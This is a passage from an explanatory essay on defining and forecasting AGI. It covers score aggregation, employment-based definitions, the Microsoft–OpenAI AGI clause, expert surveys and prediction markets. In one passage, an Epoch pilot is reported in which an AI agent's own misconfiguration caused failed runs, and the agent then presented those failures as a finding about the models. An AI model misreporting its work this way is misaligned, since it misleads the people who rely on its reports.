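| Mean | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| Minimum | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Number of abilities at 50 or above | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Number of abilities at 90 or above | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The mean score suits work made up of separate jobs that each use one ability. If a score is the chance of doing such a job correctly, and each ability is needed equally often, a system that scores 60% on every ability gets 60 jobs in 100 right on average. So does a system that scores 100% on half the abilities and averages 20% on the rest. The uneven system may still be more useful, because its owner can give it the jobs it does perfectly and hand the rest to a person, while the even system makes mistakes on every kind of job.

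The geometric mean suits jobs that need every ability in turn. If a job has ten steps, one for each ability, the even system finishes about six jobs in a thousand (0.6<sup>10</sup>) and the uneven one about three in ten thousand (0.2<sup>5</sup>). The geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as this calculation.

Using the minimum score works best when one serious weakness is enough to disqualify a system. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a scheme that takes a system's worst result in each family of abilities and awards a level only if the system passes the threshold in every family. Counting the abilities above a threshold is closer to the "most tasks" rule in *Levels of AGI*. In the last two rows of the table, the even system scores higher with a threshold of 50 but lower with a threshold of 90.

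Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest components. That comparison supports using a system's lowest ability score as its overall score, which would give GPT-5 a zero, but their headline figure is the sum of the scores. They do warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

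The geometric mean has a different problem because it is very sensitive to scores near zero. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 100 for memory storage, which makes its geometric mean 0. A score of 1 would have raised the mean to 39, but a score of 10 would have raised it only to 49. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a grader decides that a system remembers nothing or almost nothing, and graders can easily disagree about that.

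Merging two abilities can have an even larger effect. McGrew's list of sixteen abilities treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's mean would have risen only from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 54.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a system's ability scores using a family of means. For each mean, the tester raises every score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean, near *p* = 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and for very negative *p* it approaches the minimum. The measure is the area under the curve of these means over a range of *p*, so a system needs adequate scores in all the abilities to do well. Using a range makes the result depend less on any one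 value of *p*, although someone still has to choose the range.

### Whether human tests work on machines

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. A machine's abilities may not follow the same pattern. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for recognising letters, a task that includes filling in the missing letter in "do_r". A person who wrote good essays but couldn't do that would be very unusual. GPT-4 can have this gap because language models receive text in chunks, called tokens, rather than as individual letters.

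The same task can also make different demands on a person and a machine. A person asked to reverse a list of numbers read aloud has to remember the list, while a language model still has all of it in its input, much like someone looking at a sheet of paper. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many human tests may be invalid for machines, and said that researchers should check a test's validity before using it.

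Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid inferring one ability from another by testing many narrow abilities directly. For example, they test spelling instead of assuming that a model that writes well can spell. They also advise rewording questions in case the model has seen the originals. But a grader who watches a model plan a two-week holiday still has to guess whether it could plan a research project. Burnell and colleagues would test each faculty with several kinds of task, which makes such a guess more reliable. They acknowledge that researchers still need to show how scores on the faculties relate to performance in practical work. Until then, a high score on "planning" is good evidence about tasks like those in the test, but weaker evidence about other tasks.

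Researchers also disagree about whether to test a system together with its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for when a system uses a strength to cover a weakness, such as searching the web because it can't reliably recall facts, or rereading a huge transcript because it can't store memories. They think this creates a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues prefer to include the tools, but accept that a history question then measures the ability to search rather than memory.

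Burnell's approach makes more sense for someone deciding whether to use a system, since correct answers are just as useful when the system has looked them up. It also fits the principle of judging a system by what it can do. But Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rereading everything will become too expensive and unreliable once a task has built up days or weeks of material. A buyer should take this prediction seriously, and a tester can check it by giving the system a task that lasts several weeks.

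### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* and would abandon the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some things with failures that few humans would make, sometimes within the same domain. Their idea of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, but they doubt that any formula can capture it. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to classify and weight them. Anyone can build a model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, but an equally plausible model will give a very different number. They consider a formula that penalises serious weaknesses, as the geometric mean does, just as arbitrary.

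GPT-5's score of 57% has no meaning apart from the test that produced it, but some comparisons don't depend on how the test weights each ability. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Whether GPT-5 was more intelligent than a particular person does depend on the weights, because GPT-5 was much better at some things and much worse at others.

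Their case is also weaker if abilities rise and fall together, because a single number then loses little information about a system. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies, including one by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. This suggests that a single score could be quite informative for comparing language models with one another, but it may not measure the same thing as a person's IQ. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, which doesn't establish human-level AGI.

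They also reject the idea that a ridiculous mistake proves a lack of general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, which would look ridiculous to a being that didn't, but nobody concludes that people lack it. Morris and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that a system is shown not to be AGI at a given level if there are tasks that people can typically do and it can't. But they don't expect an AGI to pass every task, so they presumably require more than one odd failure. The number depends on what percentage of tasks an AGI must pass, which they declined to set.

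Users' main difficulty is often that they can't predict where a system will fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current abilities "jagged" because leading systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A ten-part profile can't show these differences between similar tasks, because each score is an average over many tasks.

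A village clinic shouldn't choose a program by its total score, or even by its knowledge score. GPT-5 got nine points out of ten for knowledge, but none for remembering earlier conversations or for avoiding invented facts. Such a program would retain nothing about a patient between visits and might make up a dose. The clinic could set a minimum score for each ability it needs, ignore those it doesn't need (such as calculus), and compare the programs that pass using weights chosen in advance. It should then test the best of them on complete consultations, including several pairs of patients with similar symptoms who need different treatment.

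## Defining AGI by the work it can do

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do rather than on a list of abilities. If a program can do the accounts, an employer doesn't need to know its score for working memory. But these definitions still have to specify which work counts, how much of it a system must do, and how well. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on these criteria for nearly seven years.

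### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a chatbot with no body would fail part of the test.

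MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compares the employment test with other practical tests. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Goertzel's robot college student test, it has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. MIRI considers the employment test more demanding than either. The employment test is also more informative before any machine passes it, because the fraction of jobs machines can do can rise gradually, while the other tests are pass or fail.

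A high fraction doesn't imply a general system, though. Ten thousand narrow machines, each built for one job, would pass as easily as one machine that could do all the jobs. Nilsson argued for a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, much as they train a new employee, rather than building special-purpose systems one at a time. The difference hardly matters for predicting unemployment, but it matters a lot when a new kind of job appears, because none of the narrow machines could learn it.

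### "Most economically valuable work"

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI defined AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in that machines must do better than people, where Nilsson only wanted acceptable work. It also has a pass mark, since "most" means more than half. OpenAI didn't specify more than half of what. (The plural "systems" also seems to let in a large collection of narrow programs.)

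Suppose a small hospital has 1,000 hours of work to do each week. A program does all the diagnosis and paperwork better than the staff do, but can't do anything else.

| Work | Distinct tasks | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Program does it better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and paperwork | 18 | 300 | $60 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Nursing | 12 | 300 | $30 | $9,000 | No |
| Cleaning and repairs | 10 | 400 | $15 | $6,000 | No |
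| Program's share of the total | 45% | 30% | | 55% | |

The program does "most" of the hospital's work only if one weights the work by wages.

The whole economy may well follow the same pattern. Economists usually break jobs into tasks with O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 of these tasks on features that should make them easier or harder to automate, such as how much training data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Exposure tended to rise with wages. These scores are estimates based on the nature of the tasks, not records of what AI has done. But if they are roughly right, AI will look closer to meeting OpenAI's definition when tasks are weighted by wages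 than when they are weighted by hours.

Counting tasks is the least reliable method, because the total depends on how finely someone divides each job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* splits a leading AI company's research into more than sixty tasks. Someone who examined cleaning in the same detail could probably divide it into sixty tasks too.

Some benchmarks don't try to represent the whole economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the strongest models, but a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do most of the work in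 any country.

The weights also need to be tied to the job mix of a particular year. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and machines now do the bulk of that labour, while people have moved into other jobs. Measured against the job mix of 1800, machines arguably passed the halfway mark long ago, although tractors are not "highly autonomous". If testers keep updating the mix, work that machines have made cheap will shrink as a share of it, and the threshold for "most" will keep getting harder to reach.

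OpenAI's definition also doesn't mention cost, unlike that of HLMI, the event forecast in most expert surveys. If the hospital's program cost $70 for each hour of a doctor's work, it would still outperform the doctors, but the hospital would lose money by using it. Supervision would reduce the savings even if the program were free. If a doctor had to spend 20 minutes checking each hour's worth of output, the 300 hours of diagnosis and paperwork would take 100 hours to check. The program would then save 200 hours, worth $12,000, or 36% of the hospital's wages instead of 55%. "Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a program that needs this much checking, but OpenAI gave no figure for how much is allowed.

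The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, raises the more basic difficulty that a machine's skill at human tasks may be irrelevant to its usefulness. New technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people used to do in it. Email, for example, took over much of the post office's work without sorting envelopes, and it would have scored zero on an employment test for postal clerks.

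### How much work current systems can do

The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole projects from online freelance platforms. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, each with the client's original brief and the work a human freelancer delivered. Scale AI, which helped create the index, reported that the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000, or 1.2%. In 46% of the failures, the work fell below the professional standard a client would accept. Another 36% included incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos and empty folders.

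Those agents are more than a year old, so their scores are now useful mainly as a baseline. AI has since become much better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These scores don't measure whether a client would pay for the result.

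Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded them by the standards it expects of its employees, and a score of 100% meant it could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

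*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it, and the models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A report with that mistake is worse than useless to a reader who doesn't notice it, even if the report meets every other item on the grading sheet.

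Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index doesn't show this gap, which is a good argument for testing models on real work.

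However, AI can do some of Epoch's work. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that AI masters, AI will always appear to be failing.

OpenAI's figures for its own research have the opposite bias, because they cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished such tasks without human help:

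| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so a higher success rate may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. This effect could be large, because success varies widely between kinds of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the average would be 52%. Switching to three monitoring tasks for every coding task would raise it to 65.5% with no improvement in the agents.

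*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The Rundown AI reports that the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

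Anthropic tries to measure AI's share of all its AI research and development, weighted by human working time. It estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half their work and agents finished 46% of that half, the agents would be doing 23% of the total.

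AI research is mostly computer work, done by people who know the models unusually well, so agents should do better at it than at most other work in the economy. If agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks these people choose to give them, AI is probably well short of outperforming humans at most paid work, especially if work is measured by hours, since so much of it is physical. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, and a change in the mix of tasks seems unlikely to explain all of the increase.

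### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a condition of this arrangement that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The charter's definition was the obvious standard to apply, but with billions of dollars at stake, two companies could easily disagree about what counted as "most economically valuable work".

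In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This is a peculiar definition of general intelligence, because a narrow product that sold extremely well could meet it, while a machine that could do any job might not if competitors had similar machines and drove the price down. It makes more sense as a term in an investment contract, since Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could pay the investors their full return. But the term was also vague, because it depended on a forecast of whether the company's systems *could* make $100 billion, whereas accountants can check whether a company has already made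 that much.

The companies revised the agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would now lose less from a verified declaration than before, because it would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 in any case. Lockwood's summary of the terms separates these from "research IP", the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models. Microsoft would keep its rights to those methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

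On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. An amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 removed AGI from the main commercial terms and made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
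|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud sales of OpenAI's API (the service through which other software uses its models) | Only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | On any cloud |

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. Foley (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. OpenAI's new statement of principles, published that month, also focused less on a future AGI and more on present concerns than its 2018 charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

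### Why the trigger was hard to use

OpenAI didn't have one settled definition of AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. A system could be smarter than most people in conversation and still need constant help to run a payroll. The companies' announcements left out the contract's definition, so outsiders couldn't judge how close OpenAI was to meeting it.

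OpenAI also had a strong interest in declaring that AGI had arrived. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would have ended its revenue-share payments to Microsoft and freed it to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft had an equally strong interest in denying it. Even an honest declaration would have looked self-serving, and OpenAI could have used the threat of one in negotiations whether or not it believed AGI was near.

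An independent panel was a reasonable response to this, but it would have moved much of the dispute to the choice of its members, whom the October announcement didn't name. Many people who know enough to judge such a claim work for an AI company, own shares in one or have publicly committed themselves to a definition. In the hospital example, a panellist who weighted work by wages would conclude from the results that the program did most of it, while one who weighted it by hours would look at the same results and disagree. Whoever picked the panel could therefore have decided the outcome through that choice alone. The panel's role was also limited to verifying a declaration, so it would have had nothing to do if OpenAI never made one.

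A sudden legal change is also a poor match for an ability that improves gradually. If agents' success rate on some kind of work rises from 23% to 46% in seven months, there is no obvious day on which payments should stop.

A company that wants a payment to depend on AI's abilities can avoid some of these problems by choosing a narrower condition than AGI. The contract could list the tasks and their weights, set a maximum cost and a maximum amount of human help, and name a tester whose fee doesn't depend on the result. It should also say what happens if the tasks become obsolete. Any remaining disputes would be about specific tests.

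Microsoft and OpenAI chose simpler terms based on a cap and calendar dates. In September, less than five months after the amendment, OpenAI's president was speaking of an "AGI era". Under the old terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether that counted as a declaration of AGI.

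## Asking for and reading forecasts of AGI

Forecasters can't replace AGI with calendar dates, as Microsoft and OpenAI could in their contract, because the date of AGI is what people want from them. They have to choose an event to put a date on, and the choice can move the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116.

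### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of people who worked on AI or its theory when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The research group AI Impacts used the same name in its own surveys for a more demanding event, as the table shows.

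| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

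AI Impacts replaced "most" with "every" and added a condition on cost, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that researchers lost confidence after 2013. AI Impacts' own HLMI results are easier to compare with each other because the wording stayed the same. *2022 AI expert survey results* gave a preliminary date of 2059, almost unchanged since 2016. A year later, Weinstein-Raun, Brauner and Korzekwa (2024), with Katja Grace and other colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and the date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The 2,778 respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, which coding agents can already do.

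The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* later gave HLMI a third meaning, AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, with no mention of cost. The median forecast among its survey respondents was 2030. They were volunteers with a strong interest in AI forecasting, so the 17-year difference from AI Impacts' result could come from the different definition, the respondents or the later date of the survey.

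### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts randomly chose which respondents to ask about tasks and which to ask about occupations. It called the event in the occupations question "full automation of labour", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.

An occupation consists of tasks, including planning the work and dealing with customers, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour therefore can't come later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year must be at least as high. Yet the researchers' answers put full automation 69 years after HLMI. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers are inconsistent with each other.

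Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that full automation of labour also requires "economic deployment". That would explain the gap, but AI Impacts told both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. The review also wrongly attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording to the 2023 survey. With that wording, a long gap would be reasonable, because doing most professions as well as a typical person is much easier than doing all of them better than anyone in the job. With AI Impacts' actual wording, the gap is a framing effect, in which people answer differently because of how a question describes an event.

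The order of the questions may have contributed. Before the occupations group gave a date for full automation, they estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a very hard case in mind. Someone thinking about "tasks" might picture something smaller, like writing a report. This is only a guess, but as a precaution, anyone commissioning a survey could word the question in two ways, put each version to a random half of the sample, and publish both answers.

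AI Impacts reports dates for both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of occupations, but most people quote only the HLMI date. AI Impacts acknowledges in *2022 AI expert survey results* that leaving the answers about occupations out of its headline date biases that date. The direction of change is more reliable than either date. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

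### A newer survey with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The institute's panel includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that:

- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical;
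- does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each one;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute's summary gives the experts' median date as 2050. However, this date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the two gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is rough, because it combines medians that may come from different people.)

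The experts' date is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though AI had advanced greatly since then and the new definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people and, as explained below, a different kind of question. A reader who treated the two surveys as one series would wrongly conclude that experts had become more doubtful.

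The panellists had to predict when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. This settles who decides whether AGI exists, but it mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about colleagues' opinions. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the others will take five years to agree should answer 2040. Such questions are also easy to misreport, because a prediction that 25% of panellists will agree with a statement is different from a 25% chance that it is true. The institute had to revise its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error involving such a question.

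Even the definition is not quite settled. A footnote to the 2026 summary describes the event as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher level than the 90th percentile.

### Metaculus and its two lists

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, tries to avoid such problems with specific tests. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has four conditions, and a single system must meet all of them:

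- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a former chatbot competition;
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences where the answer depends on common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

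Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set harder conditions for full AGI:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to unmask the machine;
- assemble a large scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware;
- average 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each;
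- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what is happening in the game. A developer therefore could not qualify by combining four specialised programs.

Metaculus still lists both questions as open. These are the community's median dates at various times:

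| When | Weakly general AI | Full AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 or later | – | April 2030 |

The big change in the forecast date for full AGI came before 2025, since Sarma and colleagues put the median forecast in 2020 at about 2070. The date moved three and a half years later during 2025 and then moved back. From mid-2025 to mid-2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI stayed roughly two years away, although AI was improving quickly.

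The exam conditions proved much easier to meet than the concept they stood for. When GPT-4 was new, Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially trained version could meet the first three conditions for weakly general AI, but thought it was too slow to play the Atari game in real time. Yet GPT-4 scored zero on on-the-spot reasoning in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The 57-subject exam has followed the same pattern. Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. Leading models have since passed 90%, but they still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

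People disagreed about which condition would be the last to be met. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted it would be the Turing test, because it is the only one with an opponent. By February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought only the Atari game condition had not been met, according to Blockchain News. Someone also has to run the tests and announce the result, and developers have little reason to bother with a 1984 video game. The date of "weakly general AI" may now depend more on whether someone runs and reports the tests than on how general AI is.

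The requirement to build a model Ferrari causes the opposite problem, because a system that could do all the world's office work would not count as AGI if it couldn't build the model. Traders in a small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, nevertheless gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would be unwilling to apply the term AGI to the first system that met all the conditions. Only a handful of people took part, so the figure is weak evidence, but the doubt is reasonable because developers can train a system for every condition on the list.

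Another market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses Barnett's exact conditions and has shown an expected year of 2036, later than any median in the table. This doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts disagree, because an expected year is an average. For example, someone who gives a 90% chance to 2030 and a 10% chance to 2090 has a median of 2030 and an average of 2036.

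### Several conditions at once

Suppose AI has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by a certain date. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it passes all four by then is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. If any system that passes one test also passes the others, the chance is 80%.

Real cases usually lie between these. Suppose AI research has a 50% chance of going well, in which case AI is 95% likely to pass each test, and a 50% chance of going badly, in which case it is 65% likely to pass each one. The overall chance of passing any given test is still 80%. The chance of passing all four is the average of 0.95<sup>4</sup> and 0.65<sup>4</sup>, which is about 50%.

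Two forecasters can agree on the chance of passing each test and still give very different dates for AGI. One who expects a single breakthrough to pass all the tests will give an earlier date than one who thinks robotics and conversation are separate problems. A survey can reveal this difference by asking for the chance of passing each test as well as the chance of passing all of them. If someone gives 80% to each of four tests and 85% to all four together, they have made a mistake, since passing all four can't be more likely than passing any one of them.

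When a forecast requires AI to pass several tests and AI has already passed some, the forecast depends only on the rest. If three are certain and the fourth has a 40% chance, the chance of passing all four is 40%.

Words like "every" create the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI can't master could delay AGI for years. If there were 100 such occupations, and AI had an independent 99% chance of mastering each by some date, the chance that it had mastered all of them by then would be 37%. Few respondents are likely to make this calculation.

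### Forecasting something other than AGI

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoided the argument about general intelligence by forecasting *transformative AI*, which he compared to the industrial revolution. This suits a funder, who cares more about what AI does to the world than about how general it is. Forecasters often turn the comparison into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

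His colleague Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known forecast of this event in 2020. She estimated how much computation the human brain does, used this to estimate how much would be needed to train a transformative system, and projected when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown that matching it would be enough. A thousandfold error in the computation needed would move the date by 25 years if affordable computation doubles every two and a half years, but by only five if it quadruples every year, which is closer to the recent trend for training leading models.

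The drawback of transformative AI is that its date depends on adoption as well as ability. Laws, wages and the supply of robots could delay it for decades after the technology exists. The term's meaning has also shifted. Fletcher and Khan describe a version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which AI is transformative once it can get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money, without revealing that it is AI. This version measures ability, and AI could meet it well before economic growth changed at all.

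The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario AI 2027, is mainly concerned that AI will speed up AI research. Its milestones therefore follow that process:

- *Automated Coder*: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
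- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.
- *Superintelligence*: AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first milestone, Automated Coder, is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a company's engineers can write 100 programs a month without AI, AI can write 110 without the engineers, and together they can write 300. The company has an Automated Coder, because it would choose AI's 110 programs over the engineers' 100. But firing the engineers would cut its output by almost two-thirds. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the milestone as "full automation of coding", which would lead most readers to expect the engineers to have nothing left to contribute.

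That model put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous one. But in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete. Kokotajlo had also reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage, from three years to one. If the length AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite task length corresponds to the milestone, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

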